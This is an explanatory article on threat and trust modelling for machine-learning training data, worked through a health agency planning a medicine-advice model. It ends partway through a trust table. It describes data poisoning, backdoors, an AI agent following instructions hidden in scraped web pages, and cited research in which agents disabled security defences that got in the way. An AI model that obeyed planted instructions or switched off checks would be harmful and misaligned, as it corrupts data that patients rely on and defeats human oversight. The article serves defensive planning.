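# Threat models and trust models for datasets and documentation when planning machine learning projects

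## Assets, trust boundaries and the planning stage

A machine learning program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. A team planning such a system first decides what the system is for, which data it will learn from and who will supply that data. Before collecting data or training a model, the team can also write two records that shape the rest of the project. A threat model lists what the project must protect, who might attack it, how they could do harm and what the team plans to do about it. A trust model lists the people, suppliers, data and documents that the team relies on, what it relies on each of them for, and the evidence for doing so. Software engineers have used structured threat modelling for more than 25 years, according to Kohnfelder and Shostack's *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025), and machine learning gives them more to include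 in a threat model.

An attacker can change what a machine learning model does by altering only the examples it learns from, whereas changing what a conventional program does normally requires altering its code or the machine it runs on. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, concludes that an attacker who controls the data also controls the model's decision rules, because the model derives those rules from the data.

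Attackers often don't have to break into a system to manipulate its model. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of an image-sharing site that trains a model to detect violent pictures. The site trains the model on hand-labelled images, a public dataset, and pictures that several users have reported. Someone who wants a particular harmless picture taken down can upload a few similar ones, report them as violent from other accounts, and wait for the site to train the next version of the model.

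The damage can also stay hidden for a long time. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a pattern in some training examples and the finished model misbehaves only when that pattern appears in its input. If the pattern is rare in normal use, the model seems to work correctly. Filters for suspicious examples are less effective against a small, careful attack than against one that controls a large share of the data. The report also cites a result showing that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Models built on the compromised one may inherit the problem. Choosing data sources is therefore a security decision that the team makes before there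 is any model to test.

### Assets and adversaries

An asset is anything whose theft, alteration or loss would harm the project. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) defines assets more narrowly, as valuable resources that an organisation owns, and sorts them into five layers: data, software, storage, system and network. The data layer holds datasets, models and their parameters, source code, libraries, and the keys and passwords that protect the rest. Ownership is a poor test for datasets, because tampering with a public dataset would hurt a team that trains on it as much as tampering with the team's own files. The data layer also omits design documents, which matter a good deal in planning.

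An adversary is a person or group who might attack, and planners describe one by goal, knowledge and access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* sorts goals into availability (making the system useless), integrity (making it give answers the attacker chooses) and privacy (extracting information from it). Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows the training data and the model's design, to "black-box", where the attacker can at most send the model inputs and see the outputs. Anything in between is "grey-box". Access is what the attacker can reach. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) uses almost the same three headings and describes access as the kinds and quantities of data an attacker can alter. This description is useful to planners because someone who can add a hundred pictures to a collection of a million poses a different threat from someone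 who can relabel all of them.

It helps to describe potential attackers concretely. *Security and Privacy* contrasts teenagers who try to slip pictures past the moderation model for bragging rights with state-backed hackers who have money, patience and skill. The hackers are harder to stop, but a team may sensibly spend more effort on the teenagers if it thinks they are much more likely to attack. Employees and contractors are also potential attackers, since they already have access.

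Three attacks on training data recur throughout the subject:

- **Data poisoning** is placing or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.
- **Membership inference** is working out, from a model's behaviour, whether a particular record was in its training data.
- **Model inversion** is using a model to reconstruct what its training data looked like, usually a typical example of a class and not an exact record.

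Membership inference, which determines whether a person's record was in the training data, can reveal a diagnosis if the model was trained on patients with a rare disease. *Security and Privacy* reports no known use of membership inference or model inversion by malicious actors, only demonstrations by academics. Both attacks still belong in planning because the easiest remedy, removing sensitive data before training, is available only then. Keeping a trained model from revealing what it has learned is much harder.

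### Trust boundaries, data flow diagrams and STRIDE

A data flow diagram shows a system's external parties, processes and data stores, and the flows between them. For the image-sharing site, the external parties include users and the curators of the public dataset. The labelling tool and the training job are processes, the training database is a store, and arrows show how data moves between them. People who contribute to a public dataset that feeds the system also belong in the diagram, even if they never log in.

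A trust boundary is a line in that drawing where data or control passes between parties or components that the team trusts differently. At the image-sharing site, the public dataset and the user reports both cross a trust boundary on their way into the training database. *SoK* (2026), a survey of colluding adversaries in machine learning pipelines, lists eight roles that help locate these boundaries: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model owner, model trainer, service provider and client. One company may fill several roles. Where two organisations fill adjacent roles, there is probably a boundary between them. The possibility of collusion is a reason to be careful about relying on one supplier to check another.

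Once the diagram is drawn, the team asks what could go wrong at each component and each arrow. Microsoft's STRIDE checklist gives six types of threat to consider.

| Threat type | What the attacker does | Example from a training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be somebody else | An outsider submits labels through a hired annotator's account |
| Tampering | Changes data or code without permission | An intruder switches "violent" to "harmless" on a batch of stored images |
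| Repudiation | Denies having done something | An annotator disowns a run of wrong labels, and a shared login leaves no way to check |
| Information disclosure | Obtains information without authorisation | A badly configured storage bucket exposes users' private pictures |
| Denial of service | Exhausts a resource that others need | A flood of junk reports fills the labelling queue and stalls retraining |
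| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers beyond those granted | A booby-trapped image file in a downloaded dataset runs code on the training server |

STRIDE can miss threats to data that come from permitted actions. A user who reports harmless pictures as violent is allowed to press the report button, so someone who looks only for unauthorised changes may overlook the threat. Shostack's *Who Are “We”?* discusses a broader family of such attackers, including spammers and fake reviewers, who do harm while using a product as its makers intended. A planner who traces every way outsiders can influence the training data, permitted or not, is more likely to catch these threats.

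### Two meanings of "threat model", and how a trust model differs

Security people use "threat model" in two senses, which causes a good deal of confusion. In the older sense, as Shostack explains, a few words such as "a network attacker" can be a complete threat model. In the newer sense, a threat model is an account of possible future harms to a particular system, usually with diagrams, lists of threats and responses, and tables that connect them. Shostack traces this sense to a 1999 Microsoft article by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg.

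Machine learning researchers mostly use the older sense, but state it more formally. *SoK* writes a threat model as a tuple of seven sets that describe an adversary's objectives, capabilities, knowledge, and access to the model and its training data. This defines what a hypothetical attacker can do, without examining a particular system, so that readers know what an experiment has tested. Engineers use "threat model" to mean a document about their own system. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, which the web standards body wrote for its own working groups, calls for a document covering the system under analysis, the threats and harms, the assumptions, the responsibilities left to others, the chosen responses, and the residual risk (the risk that remains after those responses).

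When planners read a research paper, they need to compare its threat model with their own project. For example, an experiment may assume an attacker who can insert pictures into the training set. That is close to the actual situation of a team that scrapes the open web. If a team's own staff photograph every item in a locked warehouse, the attacker would have to be an insider or a burglar, and the team may reasonably rank the threat lower. Which case applies depends on the project, so the engineer has to make that judgement in the project's own threat model.

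Shostack's four standard questions for threat modelling are what we are working on, what can go wrong, what we are going to do about it, and whether we did a good job. They suit people who are creating a system and can read its code or talk to its developers. For people judging a system that somebody else made, Shostack proposes four others: what have they delivered, how will it hurt us, can we protect ourselves, and should we even use it? A machine learning team that uses other people's data is usually in both positions, because it creates its own pipeline but must judge a purchased or downloaded dataset as an outsider, using whatever the supplier chose to disclose.

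A threat model starts from what could go wrong, while a trust model starts from what the team takes for granted. A contractor who labels images, for example, can appear in both. The threat model treats the contractor as a possible source of harm, since an annotator might mislabel images through carelessness or because someone paid them to, and the planned response might be to have a second person label a sample. The trust model records that the team depends on the contractor for accurate labels, along with the grounds for that dependence, such as a trial batch that the team checked. If it lists no grounds, the team is relying on the contractor without evidence. The team may decide to do so, but it should be aware that it is.

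Many teams keep no separate trust model. They record its contents in the parts of the threat model that W3C labels assumptions and responsibilities left to others, or don't record them at all. Provenance, the recorded origin of data and the changes made to it since, is an especially important ground for trust. The US intelligence community's definition of data integrity, quoted in *AI Data Security*, bases integrity on how far people can trust the data because of its provenance and lineage. A hash can show that a file has not changed in transit, but this covers only part of integrity because the file may have been wrong from the start.

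### Documents as records and as assets

Documentation has two conflicting roles, the first of which is to record decisions. Kohnfelder and Shostack call the threat model document "the primary engineering record of the security analysis", and note that even a reader with the full source code cannot recover everything in it, because some choices and operating procedures never appear in code. A reader likewise cannot tell from a folder of images who took them, why the collectors left some out, or what instructions the annotators had. A datasheet, which describes a dataset's origin, contents, collection and intended uses, can preserve those facts.

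The documents' second role is as assets, which can fail in ways that hurt the project. A datasheet may be false. If a supplier writes that experts labelled the data when an automatic tool did, decisions based on that claim may be wrong too. A datasheet may also be out of date, for example because the supplier added a million records and nobody revised the description. An attacker may also steal a design document, or simply read it. Foundjem and colleagues describe attackers who begin by searching a target's technical blogs and preprints. Details of the training data or the model's design move an attacker from black-box towards white-box knowledge.

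Sources disagree about how much to publish. *Security and Privacy* lists secrecy about the training data, architecture and pipeline as a defence against poisoning, because an attacker without those details finds it harder to predict what a poisoned example will do. Kohnfelder and Shostack argue for publishing threat models. They answer the worry about a "roadmap for attackers" by saying that a threat model describes how a team has secured its product, and that if disclosure looks dangerous, the product probably has a weakness the team should fix. They would still remove private and internal details first. They also accept secrets as an extra layer of defence, as with banknotes, which everyone knows have hidden features but few people know what those features are.

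The position paper leaves tests of its claims to future work, and it mostly covers products that are finished or nearly so. A threat model from the planning stage is different because it lists threats that nobody has responded to yet. The case for keeping that draft private is much stronger than the case for hiding the final version, so a team can consistently support keeping the draft private and publishing the final version.

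### Where planning sits in the life cycle

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is the usual reference for the stages of an AI project. *AI Data Security* lists the framework's six stages as Plan and Design, Collect and Process Data, Build and Use Model, Verify and Validate, Deploy and Use, and Operate and Monitor. According to the framework's *Audience* chapter (2023), risk management ideally starts in Plan and Design and continues through every later stage. NIST is revising the framework, partly because the White House instructed it in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but that instruction does not concern the order of the stages.

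*AI Data Security* lists security tasks and risks for each stage. It places threat modelling under Plan and Design, and the only data risk it lists there is the data supply chain, meaning the danger that outside data is already bad when it arrives or is poorly protected afterwards. It adds malicious modification at the second stage and drift, the gradual change of incoming data away from what the model learned, at the fifth. The main threat during planning therefore comes from the choice of data supplier.

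Planning and data collection overlap more in practice than six numbered stages suggest. The framework's *Appendix A* assigns the same group of "AI Design" people to document objectives, assumptions and requirements and to gather and clean the data. The US Food and Drug Administration's *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations* divides the life cycle into seven phases. It also starts with planning and design, and includes a plan for data collection and quality in that phase. Decisions about data are therefore part of planning, even though the data arrives later.

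### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether threat modelling makes projects safer includes case studies and controlled studies. In a case study, someone applies a threat modelling method to one system and reports the results. This can show that the method is workable, but not that it is better than another method, because there is no comparison. Controlled studies add a comparison by giving people or language models the same system to examine and scoring what they find. However, the scores depend on someone's judgement of which threats are real, and a system described on paper is tidier than a live project.

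Poisoning experiments show what an attacker can achieve with the access that the experimenters grant, but not how likely anyone is to get that access. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across different ones. Surveys, interviews and field studies show what teams do, or at least what they say they do, but usually not whether it prevented an attack. Audits of documentation can count how many datasheets have an entry for, say, collection method, but checking whether those entries are true takes far more work.

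Recorded incidents are the best proof that a threat is real, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because they include only attacks that someone noticed and reported. Kohnfelder and Shostack warn against inferring much from an absence of incidents, since severe weaknesses can go unexploited for years. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training, and they document only a handful of cases. Published catalogues of threats rely heavily on laboratory research for the same reason. Of the 93 threats that Foundjem and colleagues assembled, 38 came from two incident databases and 55 from the research literature.

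## Building a threat model before data is collected

Suppose that a national health agency wants a language model that answers the public's questions about medicines. It plans to download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. The agency will scrape 2 million web pages, a hospital will supply 40,000 patient records, and a contractor's staff will write 10,000 example answers. The agency has a budget and a two-page proposal but has not yet collected any data.

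Principle 1.2 of the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Machine learning principles* is to model the threats to the system. The centre suggests starting with a high-level threat model, refining it during development, and involving people who understand the whole system, not only the machine learning. *SecMLOps* (2026) describes a STRIDE analysis of a pedestrian-detection system in which a security engineer ran the sessions, an architect mapped the components, and a data scientist pointed out weaknesses specific to machine learning. The health agency should add a pharmacist, because the other three are unlikely to know which wrong answers could kill somebody.

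### Purpose, harm and assets

The team first writes down the model's purpose, which is to answer adults' questions about licensed medicines in plain language. Then the team works out what would happen if the model failed. The National Cyber Security Centre suggests imagining that the error rate suddenly rises, whether through an attack or because the questions have changed. The team needs to work out how anyone would notice, since the model can't be relied on to report its own errors, and what the rest of the system would do.

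Under the agency's proposal, the website shows the model's answers directly, so a wrong dose would go straight to a patient, and the agency would probably learn of it from a complaint or a hospital admission. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, published in 2026, recommends deciding early what a system must never do. So the agency decides that the model must never state a dose in its own words, and must show the dose from the approved leaflet instead. The exercise has changed the product before anyone has drawn a diagram. *Threat modeling in practice*, from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, notes that threat modelling can find weaknesses in a concept or its requirements as well as in a design.

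Next come the assets. The three datasets and the model files are obvious. Microsoft, in a 2026 article on its development process, argues that training data and model weights need protection equivalent to source code. The agency's team also lists some things that are easier to forget:

- **Labels.** Staff will mark each scraped page as reliable or unreliable. Someone who flips a label can get a false page into the training set without touching the page.
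- **Annotation guidelines.** These tell the contractor's staff how to write answers. One altered sentence about mixing painkillers and alcohol could affect hundreds of answers, all of which would follow the instructions correctly.
- **Test questions.** If these leak into the training data, the model may pass its tests by having memorised them.
- **Design documents.** They name the base model and the websites to scrape. The National Cyber Security Centre warns that an attacker who knows the base model can develop an attack on a copy of it and then use the attack on the finished product.
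- **Public trust.** Microsoft finds that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, although failures there do the most lasting damage.

### Data flows and trust boundaries

The first drawing of a system can be simple. MITRE and MDIC's *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), funded by the US Food and Drug Administration, uses a fictional ankle monitor that predicts strokes as an example. Its first diagram shows only the monitor, a phone app and a cloud service. The second adds the doctor's computer and the app store, which exchange data with the product but which the manufacturer doesn't control.

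In words, the health agency's data flows are these:

1. Web publishers' pages go to a scraper, which writes them to a page store.
2. The hospital sends its records to a record store.
3. The contractor's workers exchange guidelines and answers with a labelling tool, which saves the answers to an answer store.
4. A model-sharing site sends the base model to a model store.
5. An AI agent, a language model that can run programs and edit files, reads the page, record and answer stores, removes duplicates and broken text, and writes the training set.
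6. The fine-tuning job reads the training set, and exchanges files with the model store.
7. A question service loads the finished model and exchanges questions and answers with the public.

That makes five outside parties, five processes, five stores and 14 flows. MITRE and MDIC suggest checking, before moving on, whether a person unfamiliar with the system could learn how it works from the documents. The agency's pharmacist reads the list and asks why the AI agent needs to open patient records to tidy up web pages. Nobody has a good answer, so the team plans a separate cleaning job for the records.

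The team then draws trust boundaries, which MITRE and MDIC describe as the team's assumptions about how parties interact, not physical parts of the system. They recommend drawing each boundary as a closed shape, because a single line can hide a flow that goes around its end. Good places for a boundary are wherever a control already exists, such as a login or a locked door, and wherever an outsider's data or code comes in. If no flow crosses the boundary between two areas, the team should still ask how somebody might get across, since an intruder can take a route that no legitimate user takes.

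The agency draws one boundary around each outside party and one around its own systems. With only these boundaries, everything inside the agency's systems would count as equally trustworthy. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) draws eight boundaries for a healthcare system that uses a language model, and assumes that flows within each boundary are secure because of mutual trust. That assumption keeps the analysis manageable but misses threats from insiders, so the agency draws two more boundaries inside its own, one around the record store and one around the AI agent.

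### Naming the adversaries

MITRE and MDIC make little use of the common advice to "think like an attacker," because team members rarely have a skilled attacker's experience. It's easier to go through the diagram and ask who can already access each part of it.

| Adversary | What they can reach | What might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | Its own pages, which the scraper copies | A seller of supplements writes pages that praise its product, and the model repeats them |
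| Contractor's worker | The guidelines and the answers | A worker paid per answer pastes in unchecked text from a chatbot |
| Insider | Labels, guidelines and the training set | An angry employee changes labels the week before leaving |
| Thief of records | Anything exposed online, or a stolen laptop | A criminal group copies the hospital records and demands a ransom |
| Compromised supplier | The base model or a software library | An intruder at the supplier alters a file that thousands of customers download |
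| AI agent with write access | The page and answer stores and the training set | The agent obeys an instruction hidden in a scraped page |

The list depends on who does the work. If the agency pays another company to run the fine-tuning, that company belongs on the list too, because a model trainer can change the training settings to influence what the model does, as *SoK* points out.

Of these six, the AI agent is the newest and the hardest to classify. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that agents combine the worst features of insiders and outsiders, because they have an employee's broad access but can act at a scale no employee could. An agent needs no motive of its own, because a web publisher can direct it with text hidden on a page. They also cite research in which agents doing ordinary tasks disabled security defences that got in the way. They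 recommend giving each agent a short-lived identity with permissions for one task, instead of the full permissions of the person who started it. They would not rely on a second agent to check the first, since models trained on similar data are likely to miss the same problems. Several of them disclose that they work for companies that sell security for AI, but their advice is easy to follow at the planning stage, when nobody has given the agent any permissions yet.

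### Applying STRIDE

The team now checks each part of the diagram for the six STRIDE threat types. The results for two flows and one store are below.

| Threat type | Web pages into the page store | Contractor's answers into the answer store | Hospital record store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone buys a publisher's lapsed web address and posts new pages there | An outsider logs in as one of the workers | A thief logs in as the hospital's data manager |
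| Tampering | An intruder alters pages on their way to the store | An intruder changes doses in submitted answers | An insider edits diagnoses |
| Repudiation | A publisher denies that a false page was ever on its site | A worker denies writing a batch of bad answers | An employee denies having exported records |
| Information disclosure | The scraper's requests reveal which sites the agency uses | A worker forwards the guidelines to a friend | A thief copies the records |
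| Denial of service | A publisher blocks the scraper | The contractor's system fails the week before the deadline | Ransomware locks the store |
| Elevation of privilege | A malformed file runs code on the scraper | A worker finds a way to edit the guidelines | A developer with permission to read records finds that the same account can change them |

MITRE and MDIC describe a shortcut, STRIDE per element, which matches threat types to the parts of a diagram where they usually occur. Processes get all six types. Data flows get only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Data stores get the same three, and sometimes repudiation, while outside parties get spoofing and repudiation. The shortcut would put the hijacked worker's login under the contractor, not the flow of answers, but where the team records the threat hardly matters as long as it does. Beginners find repudiation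 the most frustrating type, and MITRE and MDIC suggest looking for places where money or legal liability depends on who did what. At the agency, that place is the contractor's invoice.

Even with the shortcut, the agency's diagram produces 97 boxes to fill in, not counting repudiation at the stores. Five processes with six threat types each make 30, five outside parties with two types make 10, five stores with three types make 15, and 14 flows with three types make 42. *TRACE* (2026), which reviews threat modelling methods, lists this "threat explosion" among STRIDE's known weaknesses, along with its dependence on a good diagram and its lack of any ranking. A team with little time can start with the flows that cross trust boundaries, as MITRE and MDIC suggest, and look inside the boundaries later.

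*TRACE* also notes that the STRIDE categories leave out who is acting and whether the action was authorised. The supplement seller, like the users who misuse the report button on the image-sharing site, does only what it is allowed to do, and none of the six categories really covers this. The agency catches this threat only because it listed adversaries first.

### Rating severity

The agency can't deal with 97 boxes at once, so it has to rank what it finds. Nagaraja and Bahsi score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiply the two scores. Their impact scale describes harm to patients: 1 means no clinical harm, 3 means recoverable harm to one patient, and 5 means life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system. For likelihood, they consider how much the attacker must know about the organisation's procedures and how technically difficult the attack is. When several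 routes lead to the same harm, they score the most feasible one.

Multiplying likelihood by severity can rank threats in a strange order. A very unlikely backdoor in the base model that could lead to fatal advice would score 1 × 5 = 5. Nonsense in the comment sections of scraped pages, which makes some answers confusing but easy to correct, might score 4 × 2 = 8 and rank higher.

Microsoft now advises against multiplying likelihood by impact for systems with very large numbers of users. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions can occur thousands of times a day in a global product. Microsoft instead sets priority by impact alone and uses likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones. The health agency is much smaller, but if it receives 50,000 questions a day, a one-in-a-million failure still happens about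 18 times a year. That is far too many when the failure is a life-threatening answer, so the same reasoning applies.

Another reason to give likelihood less weight is that nobody knows how to measure it. For this reason, MITRE and MDIC advise against assigning probabilities to attacks by people. *TRACE* reports that DREAD, Microsoft's companion scoring scheme for STRIDE, fell out of use because its scores were too subjective. But ranking by impact alone doesn't help a health agency much, since many of its threats could lead to a death. A reasonable compromise is to sort by impact and break ties by likelihood.

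Nagaraja and Bahsi treat leaked health records as one of an attacker's three main goals, but the wording of their clinical impact scale covers only clinical harm and system failure. On a literal reading, the theft of all 40,000 records might score a 1, so the agency adds a line that scores exposure of identifiable patients as a 4.

### Choosing responses and filling in the register

The agency can avoid, reduce, transfer or accept each threat. Avoiding a threat means removing what it applies to. A thief can't steal data that the agency never collected, so this option is easiest during planning. Reducing a threat means adding a control that makes the attack harder or less harmful. Transferring it means giving somebody else responsibility for it, and accepting it means that a named person agrees to live with the risk.

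MITRE and MDIC worry most about teams that accept or transfer risks silently. If nobody records a decision about a threat, somebody still carries the risk, and it may be a patient who doesn't know about it. Their example is a manufacturer that assumes its device will always be on a secure network, which leaves the hospital to handle the entire problem without knowing what to defend against. The health agency could easily transfer risk in the same way with a contract clause saying that the contractor is responsible for quality.

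Published lists of controls can help the team find responses. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, covers the whole life of an AI system, and much of its advice applies from the start. Of the 15 families of controls in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, 12 appear in the design phase. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* for that phase include vetting data vendors rigorously, checking that the project collects only valid and authorised data, giving staff access only to the sensitive data they need, and keeping backups that nobody can alter. The design chapter of the life-cycle guide also recommends verifying datasets and code with hashes and digital signatures, and using differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one record.

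RAND groups what needs protecting into algorithms, computing power, data and people. Reading these headings, the agency's team notices that its asset list has no people on it, although two engineers will hold every administrator password. The guide is less useful for deciding what to do first. RAND ranks controls by a weighted sum of the published threats that each one addresses, and offers the ranking only as a starting point. Encryption ranks high on such a list because it addresses many threats, but the agency needs its own threat model to see that encryption does not protect against a publisher who posts false doses on a public page.

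Five rows of the finished register look like this. The two numbers are impact and likelihood.

| No. | Threat | Severity | Planned response | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | A web publisher, or someone who buys its lapsed address, posts false medical advice that the scraper copies | 5, 3 | Reduce: scrape only sites that a pharmacist has approved; keep dated copies so that the team can remove a bad site and retrain | Data lead | Open; approved list due before scraping starts |
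| M2 | Hidden text on a page leads the AI agent to alter the training set | 5, 3 | Reduce: give the agent a temporary account that can write only to a holding area; a person checks and releases each batch | Pipeline engineer | Open; team has agreed the design change |
| M3 | The base model contains a backdoor | 5, 1 | Accept, after comparing the file's hash with the publisher's and testing the model on medicine questions | Medical director | Director has accepted the risk until the base model changes |
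| M4 | A thief copies the hospital records | 4, 3 | Avoid for names, addresses and free-text notes, which the hospital deletes before transfer; reduce for the rest through encryption and limited access | Privacy officer | Hospital has agreed; test transfer due next month |
| M5 | An outsider takes over a contractor worker's account and submits harmful answers | 4, 3 | Transfer: the contract describes this threat, makes the contractor responsible for account security and requires notice within 24 hours; reduce: a pharmacist checks 500 answers | Contract manager | Open; clause is in the draft contract |

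Each row leaves some residual risk. In M4, somebody might still recognise a patient from a rare combination of diagnosis and dates. In M3, nearly all the risk remains, because neither a matching hash nor ordinary tests can rule out a backdoor. The director accepts it because the agency can't afford to train a model from scratch. The contract in M5 transfers the duty to secure the accounts, and perhaps the cost of a failure, but a patient who follows a harmful answer is still harmed.

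The pharmacist's check in M5 is also weak against a deliberate attack. If 100 of the 10,000 answers are wrong through carelessness, a random sample of 500 will miss all of them less than 1% of the time. If an attacker has planted ten wrong answers, the sample will miss all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The pharmacist would be more likely to catch the attack by reading every answer that mentions an overdose or a dangerous combination of medicines, and sampling the rest. The team can write this into the plan now, before it agrees how many hours of a pharmacist's time to pay for.

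### Microsoft's questions and Shostack's objection

The first and last rows of the register treat data from outside as possibly bad even when its supplier is honest. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) instructed teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. They called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect it and projects depended on uncurated public datasets. In their example, a company scrapes oil futures prices from a well-known website, and an attacker later breaks into the site and can feed the company's model any numbers they like. Trusting the site was reasonable when the company started, and nothing on the company's own side has changed since.

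The guidance is old now, and many of its examples concern systems that sort things into categories, such as spam filters. Its review questions have aged better. The health agency can use several of them to check its draft:

- *How would the team know if someone had poisoned the data?* For the contractor's answers, the pharmacist might notice. For 2 million web pages the draft has no good answer.
- *Who can contribute to the data?* Two of the approved health sites let readers post comments, so approving a site also lets in its commenters. The team changes M1 so that the scraper takes only the articles.
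- *Can the provider warn its customers after a break-in?* The hospital and the contractor can. The web publishers don't know that the agency is using their pages, so no warning will come from them.
- *Could the team trace a bad entry to the point where it came in, and go back to an earlier model?* The dated copies in M1 make this possible for web pages, but the draft keeps no earlier versions of the answers.

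Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) also wrote a companion guide for ranking such attacks. It includes the threat in M3, tampering with a model on a popular sharing site.

Adam Shostack, whose four questions the previous section described, welcomed the guidance in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). But he was puzzled that Marshall and colleagues had put their rule about compromised data under a heading about changing how teams view trust boundaries. The advice seemed to be that teams should consider where their training data comes from and notice the trust boundaries there. Teams can do that by keeping track of all the boundaries, without a new idea of what a boundary is.

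Shostack is right that there was always a trust boundary between a team and its data suppliers. Overlooking this could lead a team to look for a special AI method when it only needs to add its training data to its existing diagram. Microsoft's rule still leaves a sensible default, which is to give a data supplier no trust until there is some evidence for it.

The Shostack + Friends Blog post also criticises the timing. Questions such as "how would you know?" suggest a security adviser reviewing a project at its end. Shostack rewrites them in the future tense, so that the team asks how it *will* know, and adds a question about what the team will do to bring in each new data source, which is only useful to ask early. This is probably the most valuable question for the agency, because it has no sources yet and will have thousands.

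The post also shows why diagrams matter. A companion Microsoft paper had claimed that an attacker needs no special privileges to change a diagnosis by adding noise to an X-ray image. Shostack sketched the system and pointed out that the attacker would need special privileges to put the altered image back into the hospital's image store. The same exercise makes the agency's position look worse. A web publisher needs no privileges, because the scraper collects the page.

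Microsoft's 2026 guidance focuses less on training data and more on systems that read instructions and act on them. It recommends starting by mapping where untrusted data enters the system, setting the "never do" limits, and designing ways to detect and respond to failures at scale. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* adds that teams should document data flows, trust boundaries and the permissions of AI tools during the design phase. It also notes drawbacks, including a more complicated system, slower responses and more work for human reviewers.

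Microsoft now writes that AI systems "collapse" the trust boundaries of conventional software because they mix data, tools and instructions in one place, which revives the old disagreement in a stronger form. A trust boundary is usually defined as the team's own record of where trust changes, so it can't collapse, but the means of enforcing it have become much weaker. A conventional program can store a web page as text and never run any of it, but the agency's AI agent reads the page in the same stream as its instructions and may follow a command that a publisher put in it. The agency should therefore keep the boundary on its diagram and enforce it outside the model, using the holding area in M2.

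### Can a team model a system that it hasn't designed?

Microsoft's 2026 guidance also contains the best argument against early threat modelling. Microsoft writes that threat modelling works only when it describes the system as it really operates, "not the simplified version of design docs", but simplified design documents are all the agency has. It could spend days on threats to a labelling tool it never buys, then miss the threats to whatever it uses instead. Worse, a full register might convince managers that somebody has dealt with security.

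The objection is partly correct. The agency hasn't chosen where to run the fine-tuning job, so it can't say whether other customers will share the machines or who will hold the keys. An early threat model will have little detail on these points. But planners can model datasets in advance better than any other part of a machine learning system. The five rows above depend instead on the purpose, the data sources, the suppliers and the people and programs with access, most of which the proposal already settles.

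They are also the part where mistakes are hard to undo. If the hospital sends names and addresses, the agency can delete them later, but copies may survive in backups, and RAND advises keeping backups that nobody can alter. If the contractor has written 10,000 answers under bad guidelines, the agency pays for them twice. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling is Measure Twice, Cut Once* cites the programmers' maxim that a team should plan to throw one version away, and notes that this version can be a whiteboard drawing instead of finished software. The post concedes that early modelling makes little sense where rework is easy. By that test, the agency can leave the wording of the website's warnings until later, but it should settle the guidelines and the hospital transfer now.

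Most writers on the subject treat the early model as a draft. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by 15 practitioners including Shostack, values "continuous refinement over a single delivery" and lists the search for one perfect representation of a system among the habits that hold teams back. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021) recommends modelling threats early and several more times during development, especially when the team adds new capabilities. This advice comes from experienced people, not from a comparison of teams that modelled early with teams that waited.

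Most of the participants in *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021) kept their threat models up to date as systems changed, though they had no common method. One modeled each new system in full and, when somebody added a component, modeled only that component and the parts it affected. Another watched the source code for changes and discussed their effects with the architect. In *Getting Started*, the Norwegian energy company Equinor tells teams to model threats before they start building, and again when they add integrations, change the architecture or introduce new data flows.

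A draft is only safe if something makes the team go back to it, because a busy team won't do so on its own. The agency therefore writes its triggers at the top of the register:

- somebody proposes a new data source, or an existing supplier changes hands;
- the team replaces the base model or moves the fine-tuning job to another company;
- an AI agent gets permission to write somewhere new;
- a supplier reports a break-in;
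- the agency decides to let the model do something beyond answering questions, such as ordering repeat prescriptions.

A change in an assumption should count as well, even if no component has changed. In an earlier study, Nagaraja and Bahsi assumed that their healthcare system would use a language model without further training. When they allowed for fine-tuning, which is common in real hospitals, the system had more ways to fail. Gekker and colleagues expect the same to happen with assumptions about what AI agents can do, and warn that today's threat models may become obsolete as the agents improve. Row M2 assumes that the person who releases each batch can spot what the agent has changed. If next year's agent makes ten times as many changes, that assumption will fail before anything on the diagram does, so the agency gives the row a date as well as a trigger.

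## Deciding which datasets to trust, and on what evidence

Alongside its threat register, the health agency needs a trust model for its data. For each source, the team records who can change its contents (with or without a login) and when, who checks it, what proof comes with it, and what would make the team stop trusting it.

The contractor's 10,000 answers won't cover all the ways people ask about medicines. To save money, an engineer has suggested having a large commercial language model write another 20,000, using the scraped pages as source material. Data that a model generates is called synthetic data, and it gets its own row.

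| Source | Who can write to it, and when | Who checks it | Proof that comes with it | What would end the trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Publishers, and anyone who buys a lapsed address, until the moment of scraping | A pharmacist approves each site, but nobody reads most pages | Only the site's encrypted connection, which a new owner can set up too | The site changes hands, or a reviewer finds a false dose that looks deliberate |
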